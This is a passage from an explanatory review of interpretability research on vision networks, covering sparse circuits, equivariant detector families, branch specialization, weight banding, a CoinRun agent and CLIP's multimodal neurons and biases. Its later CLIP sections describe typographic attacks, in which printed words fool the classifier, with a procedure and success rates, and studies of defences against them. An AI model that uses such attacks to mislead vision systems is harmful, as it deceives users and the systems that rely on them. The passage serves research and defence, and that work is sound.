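Later experiments have removed connections to measure the effect. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* isolates the part of AlexNet that computes each class and measures how well that part can replace the original output. A median of 5% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the full network's score. With about 13% of the connections, the typical score was nearly twice that of the full network. The proposed explanation is that the full network needs inhibition to manage competition between pathways.

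A small part of a network may be enough to explain how it detects one class. But if the hypothesis is right, many of the discarded connections keep classes from interfering with one another, so a complete account of how the network arrives at one answer over another would have to include them.

Another approach is to train networks that have few connections. *Visualizing Weights* raised this possibility but warned that the findings might not carry over to ordinary networks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues trained language models with most of their weights fixed at zero, then removed everything that a simple task didn't need. The remaining circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in comparable ordinary models, and often contained neurons for recognizable concepts with a few straightforward connections. Sparser weights also made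 the models less capable. They found that larger models improve this trade-off, but that it is still hard to go beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights and keep the circuits interpretable.

### From one circuit to a network

Polysemantic neurons were the more serious obstacle at the time. Gorton calls them a roadblock for circuit analysis based on neurons. In principle, researchers can read the weights between directions instead. If $u$ is a direction in one layer, $v$ is a direction in the next, and $W$ is the matrix of weights between the two layers at one relative position, then the connection between the two features is $u\,W\,v^{T}$.

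In the example with dogs and cars, the car output has a weight of 1 from each of the two neurons. The car feature lies along (1, 1), so its connection to the car output is 1 + 1 = 2. The poodle feature lies along (1, 0), so its connection is 1. The poodle connection exists only because the two features share a neuron, not because poodles help to identify cars, and the constant of −1 cancels it. So even someone who knows all the right directions will find connections that only look meaningful.

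*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (2026) still identifies superposition as the source of the main difficulties in reading weights directly. The first difficulty is that a neuron can contribute to different features in different contexts. In InceptionV1, many features are also spread across the branches of a block, so their weights pass through several bottlenecks and a researcher has to put them back together.

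Human labour was the other constraint. The curve family took the team months, and its weights, about 50,000 of them, are a small part of the millions in InceptionV1. They are also in the early layers, where symmetry saves the most work. A curve can have any orientation, but photographs seldom show dogs' heads upside down, so later layers are less likely to contain a dozen rotated copies of one detector.

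In 2020, Olah told his audience that no one understood any non-trivial neural network, and posed the challenge of fully explaining just one. He also asked whether researchers might never see some features because each is only a small part of many neurons. He suggested two ways to save work on larger models. Model diffing, on which Goh had unpublished work, could save researchers from starting from scratch with each new network. Finding structure above the level of single circuits could let them explain many neurons at once.

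## Finding patterns across many neurons

Three of the nine Circuits articles look for patterns across many neurons. One, from December 2020, covers detectors that occur in rotated, mirrored or recoloured copies. Of the two from April 2021, one describes how similar detectors gather in one part of a divided layer, and the other addresses why the weights of a network's last convolutional layer form stripes. All three began with a pattern that someone noticed in a trained network. Only some of the evidence comes from retraining a network after changing it or the photographs it learns from.

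### Copies of one detector

Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Naturally Occurring Equivariance in Neural Networks*, asked how far the neurons of a vision network are altered copies of one another. They call the pattern equivariance, a term from the mathematics of symmetry. A function $f$ is equivariant if

$$f(g \cdot x) = g \cdot f(x)$$

for every transformation $g$ in some set. Transforming the picture $x$ first and then applying $f$ gives the same result as applying $f$ first and then transforming its output.

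Convolution guarantees equivariance for shifts, because moving the picture moves the activations with it. For the ten curve detectors in mixed3b, rotating the picture by a tenth of a turn around one position gives roughly the same list of activations at that position, moved along by one place. An invariant detector has the same activation however the picture turns.

Olah and colleagues found other kinds of copies too:

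| Change | Example | Where it is common |
|---|---|---|
| Rotation | Curves, lines, high-low frequency | Early layers |
| Size | Circles | Small ones in early layers, large ones later |
| Hue | One colour surrounded by its opposite | Up to the seventh or eighth layer |
| Hue and rotation together | One colour beside its opposite | Early layers |
| Left-right flip | Dog snouts, a human beside an animal | Middle layers |

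Some families repeat before a full turn. Line detectors repeat after half a turn, and detectors for hatched textures repeat after a quarter turn. Other families fit the definition only loosely. Detectors for dogs with short and long snouts are one example, because no simple operation on a photograph lengthens a snout.

### Counting the distinct weights

If the detectors are copies, the weights that build them should repeat as well. For a transformation $T$, the rule is

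$$W_{a \to b} = W_{T(a) \to T(b)}$$

so the connection between two neurons depends only on how they are related. High-low frequency detectors show this most simply, because they share the same inputs and only the pattern of weights rotates. The reverse also happens. Colour contrast detectors in several orientations combine into one that detects a colour surrounded by its opposite, using the same kind of rotating pattern with inputs and outputs swapped.

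When both layers contain rotated copies, the saving is larger. Take four early curve detectors and four full ones, each a quarter turn apart. Every pair has a 5 by 5 grid of weights, which makes 16 grids and 400 weights. With exact symmetry, the grids are

$$\begin{pmatrix} A & B & C & D \\ D & A & B & C \\ C & D & A & B \\ B & C & D & A \end{pmatrix}$$

where each row is a full detector, each column is an early one, and each grid also rotates with its full detector. $A$ connects detectors with the same orientation, and $C$ connects those with opposite ones. There are only four distinct grids, or 100 weights, to explain.

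Left-right symmetry would reduce the number of distinct weights further. Flipping an arch leaves it unchanged, so $A$ and $C$ must each be symmetrical, with 15 distinct weights. The flip swaps the curves that face left and right, so $D$ must mirror $B$. That leaves 15 + 15 + 25 = 55 distinct weights.

Olah and colleagues chose the four detectors for their clean weights and even spacing. The argument is weakest where they didn't measure how closely the rule holds across whole families. They warn that one copy may have slightly different connections or a small exception, which an explanation of the family would miss. Researchers also have to go through the neurons to find the families, which is part of the work equivariance should save.

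Convolution already lets researchers study one neuron per feature instead of tens of thousands of shifted copies. Olah and colleagues suggest that the right architecture for future networks, with more symmetries built in, might make early vision simpler by "another order of magnitude".

The researchers trained a network loosely based on InceptionV1, but forced half its neurons to come in 16 rotated copies and the other half to be invariant to rotation. They didn't tune it, and its accuracy was "abysmal". It still learned detectors for curves, object boundaries, parting fur and divots (sharp curves that stick out), much like families of neurons in InceptionV1's mixed3b layer. They count this as a successful prediction.

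The design guaranteed rotated copies, so the result supports only the prediction about what the copies would detect. The researchers also judged the match from pictures, so they may have seen what they expected. But the network could have used its rotated neurons for something else, so the result is better evidence than another example from InceptionV1 would be.

### Later tests of symmetry

Gorton's group crosscoder, which recovered many of the feature families in mixed3b, also measures each feature's symmetry automatically. Gorton compared what the crosscoder had learned about a feature in one rotation with what it had learned in the others. A curve feature matched itself again only after a full turn, and a line feature after half a turn. She showed this for only three features. The test also rotates pictures, so it gives little evidence about whether the weights repeat.

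*Investigating how ReLU-networks encode symmetries* (2023) compares weights directly. In one experiment, a small network learned to give each photograph and its mirror image the same scores. Mirroring the 128 filters in its second layer and reordering their channels gave filters close to the originals. This is the rule for $W$ applied to reflection. This network's training explicitly rewarded that symmetry, whereas nothing in InceptionV1's training rewarded rotated copies of a curve detector.

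A theorem in *Identifiable Equivariant Networks are Layerwise Equivariant* (Shahverdi, Marchetti and colleagues, 2026) helps to explain the result. It shows that for any network that is equivariant from input to output, some choice of weights computes the same function with every layer equivariant too, provided that the function determines the weights in an appropriate sense. This fits left-right flips well, since a mirrored beagle is still a beagle. It explains rotated curve detectors less well, because there is no obvious reason for a classifier trained on upright photographs to treat upside-down ones the same way. Those detectors more likely arise because ordinary photographs contain curves in every orientation.

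Newer measurements also show that the early layers are the most equivariant. *SEIS* (2026) tested a residual network with affine transformations, which include rotations and shifts. The network's equivariance score was about 0.95 in early layers and fell with depth, and its invariance score rose from about 0.11 to 0.34. These scores describe whole layers, so they don't show that individual neurons are copies.

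Convolution may not be necessary for this kind of symmetry either. *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* (2026) cites a finding that transformers, a newer type of network, can become more equivariant than convolutional networks after training on transformed copies of the data. It also cautions that existing measures of equivariance involve ad hoc decisions or suit only certain transformations and data.

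### Why similar neurons share a branch

The parallel branches in a network such as InceptionV1 can't exchange information until a later layer combines their outputs. In *Branch Specialization* (2021), Voss, Goh and colleagues asked whether such branches develop separate functions.

The earliest example Voss and colleagues knew of was AlexNet, whose designers split its first two layers between two graphics processors for efficiency. The designers noticed that, after training, one branch had black-and-white Gabor filters and the other had detectors for broad patches of colour. Voss and colleagues found that this division of features continued into the second layer, but in the later layers they saw only dozens of small clusters, which might have been noise.

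InceptionV1 has clearer cases. All nine detectors in mixed3a that contrast colour with black and white are in the branch with 5 by 5 windows, which has only 32 of the layer's 256 neurons. If their places were random, the probability would be

$$\frac{32}{256} \cdot \frac{31}{255} \cdots \frac{24}{248} \approx 2.5 \times 10^{-9}$$

which agrees with the article's figure of less than 1 in $10^8$. In mixed3b, all 30 curve-related neurons are in a branch with 96 of the 480 neurons, and the article puts the probability below 1 in $10^{20}$.

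The team picked these families after looking at the network, so such calculations overstate how unlikely the pattern is to arise by chance. Even so, searching through a thousand combinations of families and branches would raise the first probability only to about 1 in 400,000. A more serious problem is that the families weren't defined independently of the branches. *An Overview of Early Vision in InceptionV1* sorted neurons partly by how the previous layer built them, and neurons in the same branch share a small set of bottleneck channels. Chance is still a poor explanation, but the exact probabilities aren't reliable.

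The proposed explanation is a feedback loop during training. If the first half of a branch happens to learn slightly more about curves, circle detectors become easier to learn in the second half of that branch than elsewhere. Once they exist, training strengthens the curve detectors that feed into them. Voss and colleagues offer this as an intuition and did not track a network during training to test it.

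Window size is a rival explanation, because a large window may suit curves better. Voss and colleagues reply that mixed3a and mixed3b contain fairly similar features, yet the 5 by 5 branch specializes in colour in mixed3a and in curves in mixed3b. So size isn't the whole cause, but it could be part of it. Training InceptionV1 again with the same window size in every branch would separate the two explanations.

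AlexNet avoids this problem because its two branches have windows of the same size. It also provides the best evidence that specialization is reliable. The split between colour and black and white reappeared when the researchers retrained AlexNet, when they divided the first layers of other architectures, and when they trained those models on photographs of places. Their claim that branches for curves are also common is anecdotal.

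### Hidden branches in an undivided layer

The same split kept coming back, so Voss and colleagues suspected that branches only make visible a division that ordinary layers already have. They looked at the weights between InceptionV1's first two convolutional layers, which have no branches. They took the absolute values of these weights, so that only the strength of each connection mattered, and applied singular value decomposition, which finds the strongest patterns in a matrix. For example, take

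$$|W| = \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 3 & 3 & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 & 2 \\ 0 & 0 & 2 & 2 \end{pmatrix}$$

where columns are neurons in the first layer and rows are neurons in the second. The strongest pattern is proportional to (1, 1, 0, 0), which separates the first two neurons from the others. In InceptionV1, the strongest pattern separated colour from black and white, and the next seemed to separate fine detail from coarse. The researchers found the same colour pattern in a version trained on places.

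This suggested that a layer with more branches would also divide by fineness of detail. Voss and colleagues trained a small model with four branches in its first layer, and the branches specialised in fine black and white, medium and mostly black and white, medium colour, and coarse colour. One model is limited evidence, and they say only that the prediction "seems like it may be true". But the prediction could have failed, so this result is stronger evidence than the probability calculation.

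The article ends with one of the expert comments the thread had promised, by Matthew Nolan and Ian Hawes, neuroscientists at the University of Edinburgh. They were struck that specialization needed no instructions specific to each branch, since many neuroscientists would expect each area of the cortex to need its own developmental mechanisms. They suggested that whatever initially separates the brain's pathways may therefore be critical. They also wanted to know whether the idea could produce predictions testable in brain experiments.

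In *Analysis of Branch Specialization and its Application in Image Decomposition*, Brokman and Gilboa (2022) call the earlier observations of branch specialization qualitative and analyse how gradient descent, the usual training method, contributes to it. In Gorton's autoencoder for all of mixed3b, the features most concentrated in the 5 by 5 branch tended to be curve detectors, as Voss and colleagues would expect, but many other features were probably spread over several branches.

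Bozoukov found examples of specialization in every layer from mixed4a to mixed4e. The 5 by 5 branch of mixed4b had features for animals in particular poses or positions, while the 5 by 5 branches of mixed4d and mixed4e had features for particular species. Colour features in mixed4d were concentrated in the 1 by 1 branch. He concludes that branches with the same window size tend to have similar features from layer to layer. This makes window size a more plausible cause of the specialization than it seemed from Voss and colleagues' comparison of two layers, though he gives selected examples rather than a full count.

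### Stripes in the last layer

Schubert found the third pattern by accident and thought it was a bug. He had used matrix factorization to draw each neuron's incoming weights in a network's last convolutional layer as a small colour picture, and many of the pictures had horizontal stripes. A striped neuron uses different channels at the top, middle and bottom of its window, but nearly the same channels from left to right.

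In *Weight Banding*, Petrov, Voss and colleagues (2021) found these stripes in InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19 but not in AlexNet. They suspected that the cause was global average pooling, a step near the end of many networks that replaces each channel with its average over the whole picture and so discards the position of everything the channel detected. AlexNet doesn't have this step, and the weights of its next layer vary strongly with height in the picture.

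Suppose a channel detects sky in a 3 by 3 picture. Its average is 1/3 whether the sky fills the top row or the bottom one. Now add a neuron with the weights

$$\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 0 & 0 \\ -1 & -1 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

At the centre, its activation is 3 if the sky is at the top and 0 if the sky is at the bottom, and averaging preserves this difference. The stripes could therefore record vertical arrangement before pooling removes it.

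The comparison with AlexNet is only an observation, and AlexNet differs from the other networks in many ways. So Petrov built a simplified network that reliably developed stripes, and trained it again with one change at a time:

| Change | Result in the last convolutional layer |
|---|---|
| Rotate every training photograph by 90 degrees | Vertical stripes |
| Remove global average pooling | No stripes |
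| Average each row but keep the rows separate | No clear stripes, but they appear in an earlier layer |

The rotation result shows that the stripes depend on the photographs and aren't a numerical error. Photographs have a consistent top and bottom, while most scenes look just as natural when flipped left to right.

Removing pooling is the most direct test of the explanation, but it also changes the network's size. The final layer now receives 49 numbers per channel instead of one, so it has about 25 million weights instead of half a million, and the network fitted its training photographs too closely (overfitting). The row experiment requires only seven times as many weights in that layer. It keeps vertical position, so stripes should no longer be necessary, yet they moved to an earlier layer, which surprised Petrov and colleagues. The pooling steps between the network's groups of layers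 may be part of the cause.

The team then retrained InceptionV1, ResNet50 and VGG19. Rotating the photographs also rotated the stripes in all three. Removing the pooling eliminated the stripes in InceptionV1 and ResNet50 but not in VGG19, so pooling isn't the only possible cause.

These interventions are the most thorough in the three articles, and they give good evidence about what produces the stripes, but the explanation of what the stripes are for has less support. To test that explanation, researchers could use the averaged activations to predict whether an object was high or low in the picture, then remove the differences between the stripes and see whether the predictions got worse. Petrov and colleagues had no practical recommendation, and they could not say whether the stripes help a network or waste its capacity.

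## Applying the methods to a game-playing agent and to CLIP

All the circuits described so far come from image classifiers, mostly from InceptionV1. Between November 2020 and March 2021, the group published two Distill articles on other models, one on a model that plays a video game and one on CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. Both articles rely mostly on the group's older tools rather than following a computation through several layers, as the Circuits thread did. Some of these tools worked better than others on the new models.

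### An agent that plays CoinRun

*Understanding RL Vision* (Hilton, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) examines a network that plays CoinRun, a game in which a character jumps past enemies, buzzsaws and lava to reach a coin at the end of the level. A program generates every level at random, so memorizing a route doesn't help. The network has five convolutional layers and no memory. At each step it receives one image of 64 by 64 pixels and outputs a probability for each of nine actions, along with a "value", roughly its estimate of the chance of reaching the coin. It trained by reinforcement learning (RL) for about 2 billion steps and was rewarded only for collecting the coin.

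Beyond the first layer, feature visualization by optimization produced only featureless clouds of colour. Hilton and colleagues changed the random shifts, tried other objectives, penalized extreme colours and retrained the network on a version of the game with randomly generated artwork, but nothing made a noticeable difference. They believe that the game requires little visual ability, so the network can rely on small patterns of pixels that behave unpredictably in pictures unlike the game's. Instead, they identified features using patches from real game pictures.

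Attribution worked better, in a more careful form than the activation times gradient of *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*. If $a$ is the list of activations in a layer and $V$ is the value, the contribution of activation $a_i$ is

$$A_i = a_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial V}{\partial a_i}(\alpha a)\; d\alpha$$

This method, integrated gradients, scales all the activations up from zero together and averages the derivative along that path. The contributions add up to the difference between the value at $a$ and the value when every activation is zero. For the earlier example $z = \min(1, e + s)$ with $e = s = 1$, activation times gradient gave both detectors 0. Integrated gradients gives each detector 0.5, because the derivative is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second.

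The researchers then applied matrix factorization to the attributions from a few thousand game pictures. The resulting groups stay the same throughout the game, whereas each set of groups in the 2018 diagrams applied to only one photograph. In the third convolutional layer, the groups corresponded to objects such as coins, buzzsaws and enemies moving left. The finished diagram shows which objects raise or lower the value at every moment of play.

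The signs of the contributions can still mislead. Suppose the value should rise by 2 percentage points when the end of a level comes into view, and the end always has both a coin and a long wall. The network could add 1 point for each, or add 3 for the coin and subtract 1 for the wall. The value would be the same either way, but in the second case the wall would look harmful to the agent in the diagram.

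### Failures, mistaken objects and edited weights

The agent failed about 1 in 200 levels. In one failure that Hilton and colleagues picked out, an enemy moved in front of a buzzsaw while the agent was in mid-air. The network had no memory, so it could not account for the hidden buzzsaw, and the agent drifted into it. In another, the agent pressed "down" to delay a jump and stepped off a box onto an enemy.

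They also searched for moments when an action turned out much better or worse than the network had predicted. They found two "hallucinations", their term for a response to an object that wasn't there. In one, a curved yellow-brown shape in the background activated the coin feature, and the value rose from 95% to 98%. In the other, the crouching agent activated the buzzsaw feature, and the value fell from 94% to 85%. Each error lasted one step and didn't change what the agent did.

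These explanations are plausible stories about chosen cases, so the researchers tested the labels by editing the network. If $v$ is the direction of the buzzsaw feature, they multiplied the next layer's weights by

$$P = I - \frac{v v^{T}}{\lVert v \rVert^2}$$

which removes whatever part of the activations lies along $v$ and leaves the rest alone. If the label is right, the new agent should run into buzzsaws but otherwise play as before. They ran each version on 10,000 levels:

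| Version | Failed at a buzzsaw | Failed at an enemy moving left | Failed at an enemy moving right | Other or several causes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.37% | 0.16% | 0.12% | 0.08% |
| Buzzsaw feature removed | 12.76% | 0.16% | 0.08% | 0.05% |
| Left-moving enemy feature removed | 0.36% | 4.69% | 0.97% | 0.07% |
| Original, with invisible buzzsaws | 32.20% | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.05% |

The effects are large and specific. Collisions with enemies moving right probably rose because enemies can turn round. The edit tested the kind of prediction that Leavitt and Morcos had asked for a month earlier, since it could have done nothing or made the agent play worse in general.

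The last row shows that the network must have other ways of detecting buzzsaws besides the labeled feature. If removing the feature had left the agent unable to see buzzsaws, it should have failed at them about as often as the original agent did when they were invisible. The edit produced only about 39% of the increase in failures that invisible buzzsaws caused. Repeating the procedure raised this to around 50% at best before other abilities suffered.

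### Do varied levels produce interpretable features?

Hilton and colleagues found interpretable features mainly in one layer, which detects objects. CoinRun randomizes the arrangement of objects but has only a few visual patterns and simple rules. They therefore proposed the "diversity hypothesis", that a network tends to develop interpretable features for objects if and only if the objects vary enough in its training data. The same should hold for simpler visual patterns and for more abstract properties of the game. They reasoned that a network trained on data without much variety can memorize it instead of learning features that generalize.

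To test this, they trained agents on different numbers of levels. Two researchers then judged how many of each agent's eight features were interpretable. Averaged over two agents and both researchers, the results were:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged interpretable |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

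The trend is clear, but the judgements are noisy. For one of the agents trained on 100 levels, one researcher called 52.5% of the features interpretable and the other 8.75%. According to the article, the researchers could partly guess the number of levels from the graphs, and they stopped once the trend seemed clear.

The scoring could also count an accurate diagram as uninterpretable. A feature lost marks if the value depended on something irrelevant, such as a background object, but an agent that has memorized its levels may use the background to tell how far it has got. The experiment is therefore better evidence that limited training produces strange features than that those features are impossible to understand. Hilton and colleagues call the hypothesis "highly unproven".

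### Neurons that respond to a subject

CLIP provided much more varied data because OpenAI trained it on pictures from the internet and their captions. One network turns a picture into a list of numbers, and another does the same for a piece of text. Given three pictures and their captions, training raises the scores of the three correct pairs relative to the six wrong ones. To use CLIP as a classifier, a person writes a caption for each class and picks the one that scores highest with the photograph. This is called zero-shot classification because it needs no further training.

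In *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021) studied the part of CLIP that processes images, mainly in a mid-sized version. They call a neuron multimodal if it responds to the same subject in photographs, drawings and pictures of written words. Neuron 244, for instance, responds to people in Spider-Man costumes, comic-book drawings of Spider-Man, and the written word "spider". By contrast, a neuron in InceptionV1 that detects people's faces hardly responds to drawn faces or text.

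The written words are part of the picture, so the neuron responds to the shapes of letters. Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, was the first to notice that it had begun to read, though nobody had trained it specifically to do so.

The article sorts neurons from the last convolutional layer into families, including people, regions, emotions, religions, holidays, brands and art styles. Goh and colleagues also estimated how many neurons they could interpret, which *Zoom In* had not done. In a sample of 50, they judged 76% (±12 points) interpretable and another 18% polysemantic with interpretable parts. They could not yet interpret the remaining 6%. This is useful evidence for the claim that the typical neuron is meaningful, although it covers only one layer and the researchers were judging their own claim.

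Some of the polysemantic neurons had meanings that seemed related. One responded to Philadelphia, the Philippines and the name Philip. The researchers suggested that such meanings overlap in one respect, in this case spelling, and then extend to different subjects, but they hadn't ruled out coincidence.

### Drawing one facet at a time

A neuron that responds to faces, logos and words is hard to show in one optimized picture, which tends to contain either one of these or a confusing mixture. Goh therefore developed faceted feature visualization, which steers the picture towards a chosen theme:

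1. Collect pictures of the theme, such as faces.
2. Train a linear classifier on an earlier layer to distinguish them from ordinary pictures. Its weights $w$ say which activations are typical of the theme.
3. Optimize a picture $x$ to maximize

$$f(g(x)) + w^{T}\big(g(x) \odot \nabla f(g(x))\big)$$

Here $g(x)$ is the list of activations in the earlier layer, $f$ computes the chosen neuron from them, and $\odot$ multiplies two lists entry by entry.

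Suppose the earlier layer detects smiles, beards and the word "joy", and a happiness neuron computes $f = \text{smile} + \text{joy}$. For the face theme, let $w$ be (1, 1, −1). The gradient of $f$ is (1, 0, 1), so the extra term is smile − joy, and the total is 2 × smile. The program therefore draws a smile and leaves out the text. Adding $w^{T} g(x)$ without the gradient would also have rewarded beards, which have nothing to do with the neuron. This is probably why Goh and colleagues found that the version with the gradient gave far better pictures.

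The researcher chooses the theme, so a face in the result is weak evidence that the neuron normally responds to faces. Establishing that requires dataset examples. Even with this method, feature visualization remained difficult on the largest CLIP models, for reasons the team didn't understand.

### People and regions

In its most detailed studies, the team repeated the blind labelling that Cammarata had done for a curve detector. He sorted more than 1,500 pictures for the CLIP article.

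Every CLIP model the team examined had a neuron for Donald Trump. Over 90% of the pictures that activated it by more than 30 standard deviations were related to him, including photographs, caricatures and pictures of his campaign hats. Mike Pence and Steve Bannon activated it less strongly. Pictures of Martin Luther King Jr. and rainbow flags pushed its total input well below zero. The team first saw this in only four labelled pictures, but it held up in 20 new ones from an image search. CLIP has no dedicated neuron for most people and represents them with combinations of related neurons.

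The plots show how often pictures that strongly activate the neuron are of Trump, but not how often pictures of Trump activate it. Rare pictures of him that failed to activate it would be hidden among the enormous number of pictures with activations near zero.

Region neurons respond to place names, architecture, clothing, wildlife and faces, and many respond to the right part of an unlabelled world map. The team estimated that region neurons make up about 4% of the layer, or up to 8% under a looser definition. Only about 4% of region neurons respond to Africa, which has about 15% of the world's population.

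An East African neuron's strongest activations came mostly from flags and country names, but its medium activations, which are much more common, seemed to be mainly about ethnicity. Someone who looked only at the top photographs would have missed most of what the neuron does. The curve detector 3b:379, by contrast, had shown only a gradual change from clear curves to poor ones as its activation weakened.

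CLIP can also represent places without a dedicated neuron. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, the model often recognized photographs the researchers had taken of San Francisco, but they found no San Francisco neuron and no neat combination of neurons such as "California" plus "city".

### The comparison with "Halle Berry" neurons

The article takes its framing from a 2005 discovery by Rodrigo Quian Quiroga and colleagues, who recorded neurons in people with electrodes in their brains and found one that responded to photographs of the actress Halle Berry, sketches of her and her written name. The Spider-Man neuron closely resembles this one, but later recordings show several differences.

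Human neurons of this kind can respond to sound, which CLIP's image encoder cannot take as input. *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes one that responded to three pictures of Oprah Winfrey and to her written and spoken name. But human neurons respond to both a picture and the matching name less often than the famous examples suggest. In *Episodic memory consolidation by reactivation of human concept neurons during sleep*, only 86 of 314 neurons that had responded to exactly one picture also responded to the matching written name.

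Associations may also work differently in CLIP's neurons than in human ones. Goh and colleagues describe a person neuron as a landscape of associations with the person as the highest peak, because the Trump neuron's activation falls gradually for less closely associated people. *Single Neuron Coding of Identity in the Human Hippocampal Formation* estimates that a human neuron that responds to one person has only about a 4% chance of responding to someone closely associated with them, but responds about equally strongly when it does. The Winfrey neuron doesn't quite fit this pattern, because it responded more weakly to Whoopi Goldberg.

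The most important difference between concept neurons in the human brain and CLIP's neurons is memory. In *Concept neurons in the human medial temporal lobe flexibly represent abstract relations*, Bausch, Niediek and colleagues (2021) studied 61 concept neurons in twelve patients. Thirty-three also responded, after a delay, to pictures of other things when the patients had to compare those things with the neuron's preferred subject. CLIP's activations for a picture don't depend on the task it is being used for.

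Goh and colleagues avoided the term "concept neuron" in case it led people to read too much into CLIP's neurons, and preferred to compare them to topics in a language model. They also admitted to shortening a quotation from Quian Quiroga, leaving out what he had said about memory. The analogy with neurons in the brain is a good description of what activates CLIP's neurons, but it doesn't show that CLIP and the brain use them in the same way.

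### How CLIP combines emotions

English has far more words for emotions than CLIP has emotion neurons. To find out how the model copes, Goh and colleagues simplified the last stage of CLIP, ignoring where things are in the picture. The score for a picture and a caption is then

$$\text{score} = \frac{x_{\text{img}}^{T}\, W\, x_{\text{text}}}{\lVert x_{\text{img}} \rVert\; \lVert x_{\text{text}} \rVert}$$

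where $x_{\text{img}}$ lists the activations of the picture neurons, $x_{\text{text}}$ represents the caption, and $W$ is a fixed matrix. For a given caption, $W x_{\text{text}}$ contains one weight for each picture neuron. The caption "I feel jealous", for example, gives large weights to a neuron for success and one for grumpiness.

Suppose the weights on success, grumpiness and relaxation are (1, 1, 0) for "jealous" and (0, 1, 1) for "bored". A picture of someone scowling at another person's trophy might produce activations of (1, 1, 0) in the three neurons. Without the division, "jealous" scores 2 and "bored" scores 1. The article gives several such sums, including "surprised" as celebration plus shock, and "intimate" as a soft smile plus a heart minus sickness.

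These short sums are simplified, because the team used a method that keeps only a few neurons for each word and then removed by hand some that responded to pairs of letters. The team checked the sums by artificially activating the top neuron in each one while CLIP processed a blank picture, and the score for the right word rose. When they factorized the weights for all the emotion words into two groups, they roughly recovered two dimensions that psychologists use, how pleasant an emotion is and how intense it is.

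### Biased associations

Some of the sums are disturbing. The one for "accepted" includes a neuron for LGBT symbols, the one for "confident" includes a neuron for overweight people, and the one for "pressured" includes a neuron for Asian culture. OpenAI lists similar problems with single neurons, including a Middle East neuron associated with terrorism, an immigration neuron that responds to Latin America, and a neuron that responds to both dark-skinned people and gorillas.

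A single neuron could be misleading, so Goh and colleagues also compared whole lists of activations. They showed CLIP pictures of written words and subtracted the average activations over 10,000 words, to remove what all black text on a white background has in common. For "terrorist", the most similar word that didn't contain "terror" was "Muslims", with a cosine similarity of 0.52.

This is good evidence that the associations exist in the model, but the article doesn't measure how often they change CLIP's answers. A neuron for a sensitive subject isn't necessarily harmful. One that responds to hate speech might help the model match a hateful picture with a caption that condemns it. The neurons are most useful as leads to biases that nobody had thought to test for.

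### Changing the answer with a written word

If a neuron responds to both an object and a word, writing the word on something else should fool the model. Goh and colleagues call this a typographic attack. One "finance" neuron, for example, responds to both piggy banks and rows of dollar signs. Suppose a classifier's score for "dog" is 3 times the activation of a dog neuron, and its score for "piggy bank" is 2 times the activation of the finance neuron. If a photograph of a dog activates the dog neuron at 1 and the finance neuron at 0, "dog" scores 3 and "piggy bank" scores 0. If adding dollar signs to the photograph raises the finance neuron's activation to 2, "piggy bank" scores 4 and becomes the classifier's answer, even though the dog neuron's activation hasn't changed.

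The team first labelled real objects by hand, and then measured the effect on a larger scale:

1. Choose a target class and a piece of text.
2. Print the text eight times, always in the same places and font, on 1,000 photographs from ImageNet.
3. Classify each altered photograph with a linear classifier that uses CLIP's features.
4. Count a success if the target class comes first and didn't before.

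| Target class | Text | Pixels changed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waste container | trash | 7.59% | 95.4% |
| Great white shark | shark | 8.33% | 62.2% |
| Siamese cat | meow | 8.44% | 46.5% |
| Piggy bank | three dollar signs | 6.99% | 36.4% |

The best attacks worked 97% of the time. In one example, adding the word "pizza" to a photograph of a chihuahua raised the probability of "pizza" to 83.7% and reduced that of "chihuahua" from 17.5% to 1.5%.

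The team found the attacks for waste containers, Siamese cats and piggy banks by looking at neurons, so these are successful predictions from the neurons' labels. It found others, including "shark" and "pizza", by trying short class names one after another, which requires no knowledge of neurons. The table includes only attacks that worked reasonably well.

Goh and colleagues compare the attack to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and less accurate at naming a word's ink colour if the word names a different colour. They gave CLIP the same test by zero-shot classification, and it had a very high error rate, though the article gives no number. People can take longer over a harder case and usually get it right, while CLIP uses the same amount of computation on every picture.

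Written labels can improve CLIP's accuracy as well as reduce it. In the blog post *Pixels still beat text*, Stanislav Fort pasted handwritten class names onto small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. When each photograph carried the correct name, CLIP's accuracy rose from 87.37% to 100%.

### Where CLIP reads, and how to stop it

The weakness persisted in models after 2021. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of printed labels that mislead a household robot, cites a test of 99 models in which such attacks reduced accuracy by 26% on average. That test, *SCAM* (2025), used real photographs with handwritten notes and found that digitally added text had much the same effect, which supports the way Goh and colleagues measured their attacks. Chatbots that accept pictures get the weakness from their vision networks, although a larger language model can reduce it.

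Later researchers have also located more precisely where in the network CLIP reads printed words. They mostly study versions of CLIP built on vision transformers, which divide a picture into patches. Units called attention heads copy information from the patches into a summary of the whole picture. In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) trained simple classifiers on this summary at every layer. The classifiers got gradually better at identifying the object from layer to layer, but could not identify a printed word until the second half of the network, where their accuracy rose suddenly.

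The improvement followed a few heads that attended unusually strongly to patches with text. Attacks became less effective when Hufe and colleagues blocked these heads' attention to the patches, and more effective when they increased it. This is direct evidence that the heads carry the written word into the summary.

In *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*, Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026) trained a sparse dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder, with a separate part for each head. Some heads had mostly features for objects, while others had mostly features for which the pictures that activated them most had only text in common. Words and objects could take separate routes to the same final feature, which would fit with the existence of neurons that respond to both. Neither study tested this on the convolutional CLIP model that Goh and colleagues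 examined.

Both teams turned their findings into defences by suppressing the reading heads, without retraining CLIP. Liu and colleagues compared them with Defense-Prefix, which instead adds a learned marker to the captions. The figures are percentages of objects classified correctly, averaged over five sizes of CLIP. The last three columns are sets of photographs with misleading text:

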